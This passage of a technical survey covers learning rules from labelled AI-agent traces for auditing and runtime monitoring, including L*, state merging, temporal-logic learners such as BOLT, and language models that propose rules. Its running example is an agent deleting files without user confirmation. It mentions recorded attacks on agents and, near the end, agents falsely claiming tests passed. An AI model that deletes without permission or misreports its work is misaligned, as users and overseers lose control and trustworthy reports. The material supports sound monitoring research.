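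Rules for agents, which are neither random nor adversarial, are mostly much smaller than the Abbadingo targets, but each label can provide less evidence. In a random automaton, two different states disagree on a random continuation about half the time. In the file agent's rule, most states accept, most steps leave the state unchanged and a violation is permanent. If the next ten symbols are random, with c, d and o equally likely, the verdicts starting from "unconfirmed" and "confirmed" differ in only 6,765 of 59,049 cases, or 11 percent. The share could be even lower in real traces, because a well-behaved agent asks again before each deletion, which hides the difference between the two states.

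Lang and colleagues believed that EDSM's performance would decline gradually as problems moved away from the average case, but later evidence is less encouraging. Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested RPNI, EDSM and a related probabilistic algorithm, ALERGIA, on MLRegTest, a benchmark of regular languages. They found that RPNI and ALERGIA did worse than theoretical results about them would suggest, and pointed out that even the shortest training strings were long. Logs of long agent runs may also lack the short traces that a characteristic sample relies on to test one arrow at a time.

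So random benchmarks probably overstate how much an auditor can learn from a given number of agent traces. The obstacle in the file agent's case is missing evidence, not NP-hardness. A greedy algorithm can learn the rule from thirteen suitable traces, but no algorithm could determine it from a thousand runs like ooocd.

### Learning by asking

A learner that can choose its own traces doesn't have to wait for informative ones. In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm for active learning with two kinds of question:

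- A *membership query* asks for the label of one trace.
- An *equivalence query* proposes a DFA and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a *counterexample*, which is a trace that the DFA labels wrongly.

L* keeps a table of verdicts. Each row is a trace and each column is a continuation, so two rows that differ anywhere must lead to different states. Suppose an auditor runs a common variant of L* on the file agent, with a grader who knows the rule:

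1. L* asks about ε, c, d and o. Only d is bad, so d needs a state of its own. L* then asks about dc, dd and do, which are all bad.
2. The table now suggests a two-state rule under which the agent may never delete anything. L* proposes it, and the grader replies with the counterexample cd, which is good.
3. The counterexample shows that the continuation d separates c from ε. L* adds a column for d, gives c its own state and asks for the labels that are still missing.

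The completed table has three different kinds of row:

| Trace | Verdict | Verdict if d follows | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε, o, cd | good | bad | unconfirmed |
| c, cc, co | good | good | confirmed |
| d, dc, dd, do | bad | bad | violated |

The second equivalence query confirms that this is the true rule. In all, L* needed two equivalence queries and the labels of 17 traces.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) notes that the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest DFA. Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a rule with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. Judging by the query count that Laumen and colleagues give for current learners, membership queries grow roughly as kn² + n log m, where k is the number of symbols and m is the length of the longest counterexample. A rule with ten states and 20 symbols would take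 on the order of 2,000 membership queries.

L* can be this efficient because it solves a different problem from the NP-hard one. The minimum consistent DFA problem provides a fixed sample and doesn't specify which other traces to accept. L* can get this missing information by making queries about any pair of traces that might share a state. With all the labels available this way, the smallest DFA is unique up to the names of its states.

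Queries also remove the cryptographic obstacle. In Kearns and Valiant's proof, the learner sees only random encrypted numbers. A learner with membership queries could choose any encrypted number and ask for the last digit of the original number, which only someone with the secret key can supply.

Random tests can replace equivalence queries, which nobody can answer with certainty for an AI agent. Parekh and Honavar use a formula, which carries over to L*, for the number of random traces to check for a disagreement with the i-th proposal: (1/ε)(2 ln(i + 1) + ln(1/δ)). With ε and δ both at 0.05, that means 88 traces for the first proposal and 156 for the tenth. If a proposal passes, it is at least 95 percent accurate, with 95 percent confidence. The test can still miss rare violations, because a rule that is wrong on 1 percent of traces has a 41 percent chance of passing a test with 88 traces.

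### What a query means for an AI agent

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) uses active learning to find out which inputs a program accepts. A membership query in this setting is a run of the program on a string, which is quick and always gives the same answer. With an AI agent, a query could mean either of two things, and both are harder.

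If the auditor wants to learn which behaviour is acceptable, they query by asking the grader to judge a constructed trace, so the agent doesn't have to run. But a trace such as ddd is only a sequence of symbols, and a grader needs to know which files the agent deleted and what the user had said. Someone has to write a transcript that fits the trace, and two transcripts with the same trace may deserve different verdicts. Some constructed traces, such as one with a deletion in an empty folder, make no sense.

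To learn what the agent actually does, the auditor has to run it again for each query. The auditor can play the user and supply c but can't make the agent produce d, so the query tests whether the agent would delete at that point, and the answer may vary from run to run. L* treats every answer as final, so one wrong answer can add a false state to the learned automaton. Suppose each run independently gives the right answer nine times out of ten. To have 95 percent confidence that all 2,000 answers are right, the auditor would need a majority vote over 17 runs per query, or 34,000 runs in total.

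L* also assumes that the learner can reset the system to its starting state before each query. For a file agent, that means restoring the folder and clearing the conversation. Parekh and Honavar mention a method by Rivest and Schapire that works without resets, but it runs one copy of L* for each state of the rule.

The learner needs fewer labels when each answer is more informative. Fernando and colleagues' algorithm, PL*, uses *prefix queries*, whose answers also reveal whether a bad trace could still become good if it continued. Many programs supply this information when they report where an input went wrong, as does a grader who marks the step at which a run became irreparably bad. For the file agent, learning that no continuation of d can be good settles dc, dd, do, dcd, ddd and dod, which reduces the 17 labels to 11. In their experiments, PL* also learned a range of practical input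 formats accurately without any equivalence queries.

An auditor with a very large log can query the log instead of the agent. *Database-assisted automata learning* (2024) presents DAALder, which merges states much as EDSM does. When two mergers for the same blue state have similar scores, DAALder postpones them and queries the database for more traces that pass through the states involved. In the file agent's case, the tie over dc would lead it to request traces that begin with dc. If the traces already have labels, this takes far less work than new runs, but it fails if the log contains no such trace. Laumen and colleagues note that DAALder was evaluated on artificial traces.

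### When the grader has no opinion

L* needs a verdict on every trace it queries. A grader may reasonably decline to judge some traces because they are impossible, out of scope or irrelevant. For instance, if a monitor stops the agent at the first violation, nobody needs a verdict on the trace dc. Laumen and colleagues study learning with three possible answers, "good", "bad" and "don't care". The aim is to find the smallest DFA that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. It may accept or reject the "don't care" traces.

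Allowing the third answer, "don't care", makes the problem hard again. Suppose a teacher has only a fixed sample, answers "don't care" about every other trace, and accepts any DFA that agrees with the sample. The smallest DFA this teacher accepts is the smallest one consistent with the sample. The teacher's answers take very little time to compute, so a learner that always found this DFA in polynomial time would solve the minimum consistent DFA problem in polynomial time.

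Laumen and colleagues' algorithm combines queries with a solver. It collects traces that must lead to different states and uses further queries to work out which states the other traces lead to. When queries stop helping, the solver searches for a DFA of the current size, and the teacher either accepts the result or returns a counterexample. If no DFA of that size exists, the algorithm increases the size by one. The proven upper bound on the number of queries is exponential, and nobody knows whether a polynomial number would be enough.

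The algorithm still does well on problems of moderate size. With a limit of 200 seconds per problem, it solved 1,805 of the 1,900 Oliveira–Silva benchmarks, which range from 4 to 23 states, while the previous active learner solved 1,073. On most of them, the solver took more than 95 percent of the running time.

Leaving some traces unjudged can also make a rule much shorter. Laumen and colleagues give the example of an online shop that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 states, because it must also track logins, logouts and other irrelevant steps. With "don't care" answers for irrelevant inputs, the algorithm found a concise automaton that describes only the bug. If an auditor's grader judges every trace, L* learns the rule efficiently, but the rule may be long. If the grader leaves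 irrelevant traces unjudged, a shorter rule may exist, but finding the shortest is again NP-hard.

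## Rules in temporal logic

The argument from NP-hardness concerns automata, but Dantas and colleagues report that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. If short temporal-logic formulas were much easier to find than small automata, the hardness theorem would matter less.

*Linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf) builds formulas from the symbols of the alphabet, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and operators that refer to later steps:

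| Formula | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | weak next | φ is true at the next step, or there is no next step |
| X! φ | strong next | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true to the end of the trace |

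A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

### The confirmation rule as a formula

The file agent's rule is

(¬d W c) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W c)).

The first half forbids any deletion before the first confirmation. The second half forbids a further deletion after each deletion until the user has confirmed again. Three traces show how the halves work together:

| Trace | First half | Second half | Verdict |
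|---|---|---|---|
| cod | true, because c comes first | true, because nothing follows d | good |
| cdd | true, because c comes first | false, because d follows d without a c | bad |
| dcd | false, because d comes first | true, because c follows the first d | bad |

The formula needs the weak operators because traces are finite. With a strong next, it would reject cod, since no step follows the deletion that ends it. With the ordinary until, it would reject the harmless trace o, in which the user never confirms anything.

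The usual measure of a formula's size counts every occurrence of a symbol or operator, which gives 13 here. The three-state automaton has nine arrows and three verdicts. Neither the formula nor the automaton is clearly easier to read. The formula is closer to an English sentence, so an auditor can compare it with a written policy, but only after learning what "weak until" means. The automaton is easier to follow by hand on a particular trace.

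Formulas have a clearer advantage when several rules apply at once. For five risky tools, each with its own confirmation, a single automaton needs 33 states, while five copies of the formula joined with "and" have 69 nodes. For ten tools, the figures are 1,025 states and 139 nodes. But some small automata have no equivalent formula, because LTLf can't count in cycles. One example is the two-state machine that accepts when the total number of c's and d's is even.

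A short formula can fit the sample and still be wrong, just as a small automaton can. The formula ¬(d ∨ F(d ∧ X! d)) has eight nodes and requires that the trace not begin with a deletion and never contain two deletions in a row. It agrees with all eight labels, so a learner that selects shorter formulas would choose it over the true rule. However, it accepts the unconfirmed deletion in od.

### How hard it is to find the smallest formula

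The change of language doesn't remove the NP-hardness. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied every combination of five operators: strong next, eventually, always, "and" and "or". They left out negation and until. For each of the 32 combinations, they asked how hard it is to find the smallest formula that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one:

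| Operators allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|
| next, eventually and always, without "and" or "or" | polynomial |
| "and" with "or" | polynomial |
| always with "and" | polynomial |
| eventually with "or" | polynomial for a fixed alphabet, otherwise NP-complete |
| next with "and", or next with "or" | NP-complete with two symbols |
| eventually with "and" | NP-complete with three symbols |
| always with "or" | NP-complete with three symbols |

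Adding operators to an NP-complete combination of the five leaves it NP-complete. With a fixed alphabet, this makes 13 of the 32 combinations polynomial and 19 NP-complete. The polynomial ones are too weak for most rules about agents. None can express even "a confirmation occurs and a deletion occurs later", which is F(c ∧ F d).

One of the hardness proofs translates directly into tool use. Suppose a good run starts with s and then uses four tools, w, x, y and z, in that order. Three bad runs each skipped two tools:

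- good: swxyz
- bad: syz, swz, swx

A formula built from "eventually" and "and" can reject a bad run only if it includes a tool missing from that run. No single tool is missing from all three bad runs, but each run lacks x or y, and F(x ∧ F y) separates the sample. In general, finding the shortest formula means choosing the fewest tools such that every bad run lacks at least one. This is the *hitting set* problem, which Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

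Mascle and colleagues also prove that, when the alphabet can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula of this kind within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest, unless P = NP. Here n is the number of bad traces, and with 1,000 of them ln n is about 7. This limit is far less restrictive than the one for automata, where the unavoidable ratio grows almost in proportion to the sample size.

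For formulas built from "next" and "and", they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is never more than three times the smallest size. An earlier version of the work, *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), had wrongly presented a logarithmic ratio as the best possible. Such a formula fixes the symbols at particular steps. For instance, X!(c ∧ X! d) requires c at the second step and d at the third. One simple way to achieve the factor of three is as follows:

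1. Find the steps at which all the good traces have the same symbol.
2. Find the smallest p such that the shared symbols among the first p steps rule out every bad trace.
3. Return the formula that lists those shared symbols.

Any separating formula must reach at least step p, which requires at least p − 1 "next" operators and a symbol, so it has at least p nodes. The returned formula has at most p − 1 "next" operators, p symbols and p − 1 "and"s, so it has at most 3p − 2 nodes.

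No such guarantee is possible for automata unless P = NP, but these formulas are of little use to an auditor. They can't separate the file agent's eight traces, because the good traces o and cd differ at the first step.

The file agent's formula also uses negation and weak until. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) cover these operators in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, though for infinite traces. They prove that learning is NP-complete whenever formulas may contain any number of *binary* operators, which join two formulas, such as "and" or "until". This holds whichever binary operators the language includes.

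If the number of binary operators has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The remaining operators, such as "next" and "always", each apply to one formula, and long chains of them can be shortened. For example, "eventually eventually" means the same as "eventually". The number of essentially different formulas to try is therefore polynomial, although the exponent grows with the limit. The file agent's formula has three binary operators (∧, → and W) if the repeated part counts once, as it does in Bordais and colleagues' measure. They expect trace length to have little influence on complexity, but some details differ when traces are finite.

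Large alphabets are easier to handle in temporal logic than with automata. Finding a two-state automaton consistent with the data is NP-hard when the alphabet can grow, because each state needs a transition for every symbol. A formula with three binary operators mentions at most four symbols, however large the alphabet is.

### Rule templates

A simpler way to limit the search is to fix the shape of the rule in advance. A *template* is a formula with slots for symbols, such as "no B before the first A". With an alphabet of k symbols, a template with m slots has at most k^m instances, and a computer can check each one in a pass over the sample. The search therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed list of templates. With 42 symbols, the largest alphabet in Cho and colleagues' agent data, a template with two different symbols has 1,722 instances. Checking 20 such templates on 1,000 traces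 of 50 steps takes about 1.7 billion elementary operations, which a computer can do in seconds.

Software engineers have long used this approach. *Investigating Program Behavior* describes Texada, a tool that takes a temporal template from the user and finds instances of it in program logs. In process mining, which studies logs of business processes, *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) fills templates with activities from traces labelled desirable or undesirable.

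The file agent's rule is a standard template in Declare, a language from process mining. The template, called "alternate precedence", requires an A before each B, with no other B in between. There are six ways to assign A and B different symbols from c, d and o, and only A = c and B = d fits the eight traces, whereas 180 three-state automata fit them. A second template, "chain precedence", also fits with the same assignment. It requires a confirmation immediately before each deletion, so adding the trace cod, labelled "good", rules it out.

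A template search can't, however, find a rule whose shape is not on its list. This may matter less for agents than for software in general. In *Agentproof* (2026), a study of agent workflows, all 15 practical safety policies fitted a small part of temporal logic whose rules translate into small automata. But somebody had already written those policies down, and an auditor looking for an unknown cause of failure has less reason to expect a familiar shape.

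When one template instance isn't enough, the auditor can join several with "and". If any such combination gives a consistent rule, so does joining every instance that all the good traces satisfy, but that rule may contain hundreds of conditions. Finding the fewest conditions that still reject every bad trace is another NP-hard covering problem. However, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the condition rejecting the most remaining bad traces uses at most 1 + ln n times as many conditions as necessary, where n is the number of bad traces. For 1,000 bad traces, that is fewer than eight times the minimum.

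### How BOLT searches all of LTLf

Without templates, the number of formulas grows very quickly with size. For three symbols and the five operators that Mascle and colleagues studied, their upper bound is 32^k formulas of size k, or about 10^12 at size 8 and 4 × 10^19 at size 13. Many are duplicates, but exhaustive search still soon becomes impossible. Scarlet, the best earlier tool for ordinary processors, can't reliably learn formulas with more than 15 nodes, according to Bathie and colleagues. Their own tool, BOLT (2025), enumerates only small formulas and then joins them into larger ones.

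For each formula, BOLT stores a table of bits, with one bit for each step of each trace. The bit is 1 if the formula is true from that step onwards. BOLT can compute the table of a larger formula from those of its parts with a few fast operations. For instance, a strong next shifts the bits one place to the left:

| Formula | cdd | cdcd |
|---|---|---|
| d | 011 | 0101 |
| X! d | 110 | 1010 |
| d ∧ X! d | 010 | 0000 |
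| F(d ∧ X! d) | 110 | 0000 |

The first bit shows whether the formula holds on the whole trace. In the last row it is 1 for cdd and 0 for cdcd, so the formula detects the two consecutive deletions. If two formulas have the same table, BOLT keeps only one, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula would not change that formula's results on the sample.

BOLT enumerates formulas up to size 8 in this way. For the file agent's eight traces it would stop there, since the wrong eight-node formula above already fits. When no formula fits, BOLT combines the ones it has, using only "and" and "or". These operators depend only on the first bits, so BOLT discards the rest of each table and again removes duplicates. It also drops many formulas for which another of the same size or smaller correctly classifies at least the same traces.

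Bathie and colleagues call the remaining problem *Boolean set cover*. It is NP-complete too, so BOLT uses two heuristics:

- *Beam search* builds combinations in order of size, but keeps only the 100 of each size that classify the most traces correctly.
- *Divide and conquer* takes over if beam search fails. It splits the good or the bad traces, whichever are more numerous, into two halves and solves each half separately. It then joins the two answers with "or" if it split the good traces and with "and" if it split the bad ones.

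In the worst case, the splitting continues until one good trace and one bad trace are left. BOLT then picks the smallest stored formula that accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one. If no such formula exists for some pair, no combination of the stored formulas can separate the sample. BOLT therefore always finds a separating combination if one exists, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest. A formula assembled from many such pairs would be like a prefix tree, consistent with the sample but uninformative.

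### BOLT's results

Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 tasks, with 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label and traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps. Each tool had 60 seconds per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with the larger families listed separately:

| Family | Tasks | Scarlet | BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Random conjunctions | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
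| Ordered sequence | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subset | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| Random Boolean combinations | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 |
| Subword | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
| Hamming | 500 | 3 | 304 |

BOLT was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 percent of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98 percent. BOLT solved 92 percent of the tasks overall, but that figure depends heavily on the random conjunctions, which make up half the collection and are comparatively easy. On the other tasks, BOLT solved 85 percent and Scarlet 53 percent.

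BOLT did worse than Scarlet on the Subset family and, by one task, on a small family based on the game Nim. It also solved fewer than half of the tasks about counters. The Subset result is relevant to agents because these formulas require several events to each occur at some point, as in "the agent performed all the required checks". Templates handle this case easily, because the auditor only has to list the events that occur in every good trace.

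A 2024 algorithm for graphics processors (GPUs) solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks with traces shorter than 64 steps, while BOLT solved 10,259. The GPU algorithm can't handle longer traces, which excludes another 4,557 tasks. Most of the difference came from the Subset family, where it solved 1,174 of 1,200 tasks and BOLT solved 710. The GPU algorithm runs many computations in parallel, while BOLT uses a single ordinary processor core. The two tools use different sets of operators, so the sizes of their formulas are hard to compare.

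These results show that LTLf learners can quickly find formulas that fit a sample, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the formulas are right. Bathie and colleagues generated the traces from known formulas, so every label is correct, and they did not test the learned formulas on new traces. With only five good and five bad traces, many wrong formulas can fit. On a sample with grading errors, BOLT would look for a formula that reproduces every error, which is why methods such as Fahim and colleagues' allow formulas to disagree with some labels.

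### Learning formulas by asking

An auditor who can obtain more labels can use them to choose among formulas that fit the existing ones. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner that keeps a list of all formulas up to a chosen size that fit the labels so far. It repeatedly compares its current hypothesis with another formula on the list and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. If it finds one, it asks a teacher for the label, which eliminates at least one of the two formulas. Otherwise the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other formula without requesting a label.

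For the file agent, if the hypothesis is the wrong eight-node formula and the rival is the true rule, the shortest trace on which they disagree is od. The teacher labels it bad, which rules out the hypothesis. The teacher doesn't have to read a formula or, as L* requires, construct a counterexample.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with five random starts each. When it compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs. When it could ask about any trace, it needed 16.2 labels on average, including those for ten random traces labelled at the start. For targets of size 7, it needed 20.9 labels to choose among as many as 5.1 million formulas. This is enough because a well-chosen label can eliminate a large share of the remaining formulas, and repeated halving reduces 5.1 million candidates to one in 23 steps.

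Computation sets a tighter limit than the number of labels. Increasing the size limit from eight nodes to nine raised the time for a run from about 8 seconds to 70 and the memory to 3.4 gigabytes. The file agent's rule is larger than any Roy and Huang tested. It has 11 nodes even when ¬d counts as one node, as it does in their measure, and more in their grammar, which lacks weak until. The user also has to specify roughly how large the target is.

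The learner can restrict its questions to traces that are possible in a given environment, so that it doesn't ask a grader about, for example, deleting files from an empty folder. This requires someone to first describe the environment as a finite model. When tested on 16 of the 36 targets in four simulated environments, the learner needed 12.5 labels on average.

A version that compared the hypothesis with only three rival formulas per round needed about two to four fewer labels on average, but it returned wrong formulas in 135 of its 320 runs in these environments. Testing on 60 random runs exposed only three of the 135 wrong formulas, and testing on 300 exposed 21, because the rest gave the wrong verdict on at most about 0.2 percent of runs. Such a formula would be accurate enough for most monitoring, but could mislead someone who read it as an explanation of the rule.

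The teacher can also give hints, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 percent. When the learner used incorrect hints to narrow its search, it identified the target in only 54 to 74 percent of runs, even when it compared all rivals. The teacher in these experiments was a program that never mislabelled a trace. One wrong label would permanently remove the true formula from the list. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human teachers to future work.

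### Formulas from AI agents' traces

No published study appears to have run an LTLf learner such as BOLT on labelled transcripts of language-model agents. Most work on agents starts from a rule and enforces it. According to *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026), people write the rules by hand for two well-known systems, AgentSpec and Agent-C (introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025). *AgentLTL* (2026) uses temporal rules to score agents' runs, block steps and train agents. In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model acting as a critic produces temporal rules, and a verifier holds the agent to them.

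Several projects come close to mining formulas from labelled runs:

- *Why Formal Monitors Fail* mentions recent work that derives rules automatically from recorded attacks on agents and reports the share of attacks that the rules catch. That figure alone doesn't show how often the rules would block harmless runs.
- Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu (2026), in *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI*, mine probabilistic rules from agents' messages and actions.
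- *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) tests whether seven patterns predict a coding agent's success, but the researchers chose the patterns from earlier studies instead of learning them.
- *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns concise formulas that separate desirable from undesirable strategies. The strategies belong to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the method works from mathematical models of their behaviour, not from transcripts.
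- *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) goes in the opposite direction. It mines Declare rules from records of software projects and uses them to build agents.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists public collections that include R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records, and STAC, with 483 recorded attack chains, so lack of data doesn't explain the gap. A more serious difficulty is that many agent rules depend on data that symbols such as c and d leave out, such as which file the user approved. Hand-written rules can use such data, since Agent-C's language can refer to tool outputs and the state of the tools. Mining methods are beginning to use it too. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) learns formulas in a richer logic that tracks how data values change, and reduces part of the task to traces that algorithms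 such as BOLT's can process.

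## Language models that abstract transcripts and propose rules

The hardness theorems and learning algorithms take traces, which are sequences of symbols, as input, but an auditor starts with transcripts, which are text. Somebody has to choose the symbols that represent the text, and that choice can matter more than the search that follows. Language models can now make this choice for large logs. They can also propose rules, which an ordinary program then checks.

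### How the choice of symbols decides which rules exist

Suppose the file agent's abstraction records the user's confirmations as ordinary steps, so that every c becomes an o. The eight traces are now:

- good: o, od, ood, odod
- bad: d, dd, dod, odd

The three-state rival machine from earlier, which treats any o as permission to delete, still fits them. If we add a run in which the agent lists the folder and deletes a file without asking, its trace is od, labelled "bad". But the good trace cd has also become od, so the sample now labels the same trace both good and bad. No automaton or formula of any size is consistent with it. A faster solver wouldn't help, because the abstraction has discarded the one fact that the verdict depends on.

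An auditor can measure this kind of loss before learning any rules. If 100 runs reduce to the trace od, and 90 of them are good and ten are bad, every rule over these symbols misclassifies at least ten of the 100.

Too many symbols cause the opposite problem. If the full text of each step were its own symbol, nearly every bad trace would contain a symbol that appears in no good trace. A two-state automaton could then fit the sample by starting in an accepting state and moving to a rejecting state when it reads one of these symbols. This automaton is no better than a prefix tree, because its transitions just store the sample. The number of states is therefore a sensible measure of simplicity only when the alphabet is small.

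An abstraction can also make a rule compact by moving its complexity into the language model. If the model marks certain steps as "deletion without permission", the rule "this symbol never occurs" needs only two states and may be very accurate. But the hard part, deciding what counts as permission, now happens inside the model, where the auditor can't read it.

### How ATLAS builds an alphabet

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let a language model choose the symbols, in three stages:

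1. The model reads the recorded runs in batches and proposes categories. An action's category describes what the agent did. An observation's category combines how useful the output was with the part of the system it concerned.
2. Different batches produce different names for the same thing, so the model merges the synonyms.
3. The model goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one observation category from the merged list.

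A program then marks the last observation of each run as a success or a failure and passes the traces to Alergia, a state-merging algorithm for probabilistic automata. Alergia produces a *Markov chain*, a state machine whose transitions have probabilities. The chain describes what the agent tends to do but does not classify whole traces as good or bad.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs, of up to 20 turns each, on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable test machines. On one machine, every route in the learned chain eventually led to success. When the agent found the decisive weakness, it exploited the weakness immediately in only 30 percent of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. That percentage is based on only a handful of cases, because the machine had only 20 runs.

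The chains can be too large to read at a glance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced two of them, with 57 and 41 states, to seven states each. For the first, they kept only states on a route to success and removed the loops. For the second, they kept the most likely transitions and merged states that lead back to one another. Merging can hide important steps, as it did in the 41-state chain, where one decisive step also occurred inside a merged group.

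To test whether the chains contained usable knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave hints from them to two small models, with 60 attempts per setting. The most effective method followed the chain during the attempt and suggested one next step at a time. It raised the success rate from 1.7 to 38.3 percent for the larger model and from 5 to 28.3 percent for the smaller one, so the abstraction must have preserved much of what mattered. The automaton's contribution is less clear, because the system also stored concrete commands from the original runs, and the experiment had no comparison with hints written directly from the transcripts. The researchers did not measure how often the model chose the right category for a step, and they have yet to test whether the chains help human readers.

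### Mistaken symbols and symbols fitted to the labels

Even when a language model assigns the right symbol to nearly every step, most long traces can contain an error. If it assigns the wrong symbol to 2 percent of steps, independently each time, about a third of 20-step traces and nearly two thirds of 50-step traces contain at least one wrong symbol.

Consistent errors are harder to notice. Suppose the user replies "fine, but keep the photos", the model records c, and the agent deletes the photos. A grader who reads the transcript marks the run as bad, so the sample contains cd labelled both good and bad. The auditor may blame the grader, although the symbol was wrong. Cho and colleagues avoid such errors by using tool names as symbols, and even an automaton that remembers only the last activity can help predict failures.

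A different problem arises if an auditor adjusts the abstraction until a small rule fits the labels. Suppose the transcripts contain 100 kinds of step, and the auditor can sort them into three symbols in any of 3^100 ways. Each way gives its own set of three-state rules. For 95 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, the Occam bound rises from about 300 traces to about 2,500. If the auditor fixes the abstraction before drawing the sample, about 300 traces are still enough.

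Symbols can be fitted to labels and still be tested fairly. In *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a parser that extracts fields such as the tool, its arguments and its result from each step, and the parser is then left unchanged. A neural network learns to sort the parsed steps into a small set of event types that help it predict whether the run will fail. State merging then builds a DFA over these event types, with a risk estimate for each state. The runs in each benchmark are split into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for setting the risk estimates and alarm thresholds, 10 percent for choosing which version to keep, and 10 percent used only for the final test.

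The DFAs averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the setting. They kept 90.9 percent of the neural network's score on a standard measure of how well risk estimates rank failing runs above safe ones. Sorting steps into event types had already lowered the network's score by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, compared with a network that used the parsed steps directly. It also makes the DFAs harder to read. The event types have no names, and steps with quite different tools can share one, so a person has to look up examples to find out what a transition means.

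### Letting a model guess and a program check

However hard a small consistent automaton is to find, checking one takes only a step per symbol, or 50,000 steps for 1,000 traces of 50 symbols. It therefore doesn't matter how unreliable the source of a proposed rule is, as long as a program tests the rule on every trace. This suggests a loop:

1. A language model reads some labelled traces and proposes a rule.
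2. A program runs the rule on the whole sample and returns the traces it gets wrong.
3. The model revises the rule, and the loop repeats until no errors remain or the budget runs out.

For the file agent, a natural first proposal is "no deletion before the first confirmation". This rule classifies seven of the eight traces correctly but wrongly accepts cdd. A model shown that error could work out that a deletion uses up the confirmation.

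The theorem also applies to the loop, because a model that writes answers of limited length for a limited number of rounds is a randomised polynomial-time procedure. Unless NP = RP, it can't reliably find the smallest automaton for every sample. If the loop fails, a consistent rule of the size sought may still exist, whereas a failed exact search rules this out. If the loop succeeds, the program has confirmed that the rule is consistent.

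Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested a loop of this kind on regular expressions whose smallest DFAs have three to nine states. A "simple" set used three letters and the textbook operators, and an "extended" set added features such as negation and counted repetition. The main difficulty was how deeply repetitions were nested. After each wrong proposal, a teacher program with access to the target expression compared it with the proposal and returned strings that only one of them matched. The program grouped similar strings, so that one pattern could represent, for example, ten strings that differ in a single digit.

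The table gives the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found an expression exactly equivalent to the target:

| Set and nesting depth | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
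| Extended, 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

In the last column, the model also had to explain what was wrong with its previous attempt, and it had up to three tries per round to write an expression that fitted all the examples so far. The extra tries helped more than the explanations. Asking for ten proposals at once and keeping the best did not help, so the gain seems to come from responding to specific errors, not just from making more guesses.

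The model started with at most eight labelled strings and had up to 12 rounds, each adding at most 250 more. Runs with random examples used up to 3,000. Liu and colleagues found that counterexamples alone usually gave more successes with fewer tokens than random examples did, and that adding reflection and repair gave still more successes but used more tokens. Each call could produce up to 32,768 tokens, so 12 rounds of three tries could use about 1.2 million output tokens for a single rule. Exact solvers can handle automata of this size, often in seconds.

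The teacher is a more serious difference from the auditor's situation. With a fixed sample, the program can return only traces from that sample as counterexamples, so the loop may stop at any rule consistent with the sample, including the rival machine. An auditor who wants better counterexamples has to get new labels.

A language model may have a different advantage over a solver because it knows what the symbols mean. To a solver, the 180 three-state machines that fit the file agent's traces are all equally good. A model that knows what "confirm" and "delete" mean would probably choose the true rule over one in which listing a folder grants permission. The letters in Liu and colleagues' simple set have no meaning, so the experiment doesn't test this. The same knowledge could also mislead the model into proposing the rule a sensible agent would follow instead of the one this agent follows.

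*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to 252,557 recorded sessions of real agents. The user describes an undesirable behaviour in words, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. If no existing detector matches, GPT-5.6-Sol writes one as a program. The program searches the sessions for candidates without calling any model, and a cheaper model then checks whether a sample of them show the behaviour. If too few do, or if the program finds hardly any candidates, GPT-5.6-Sol revises the program.

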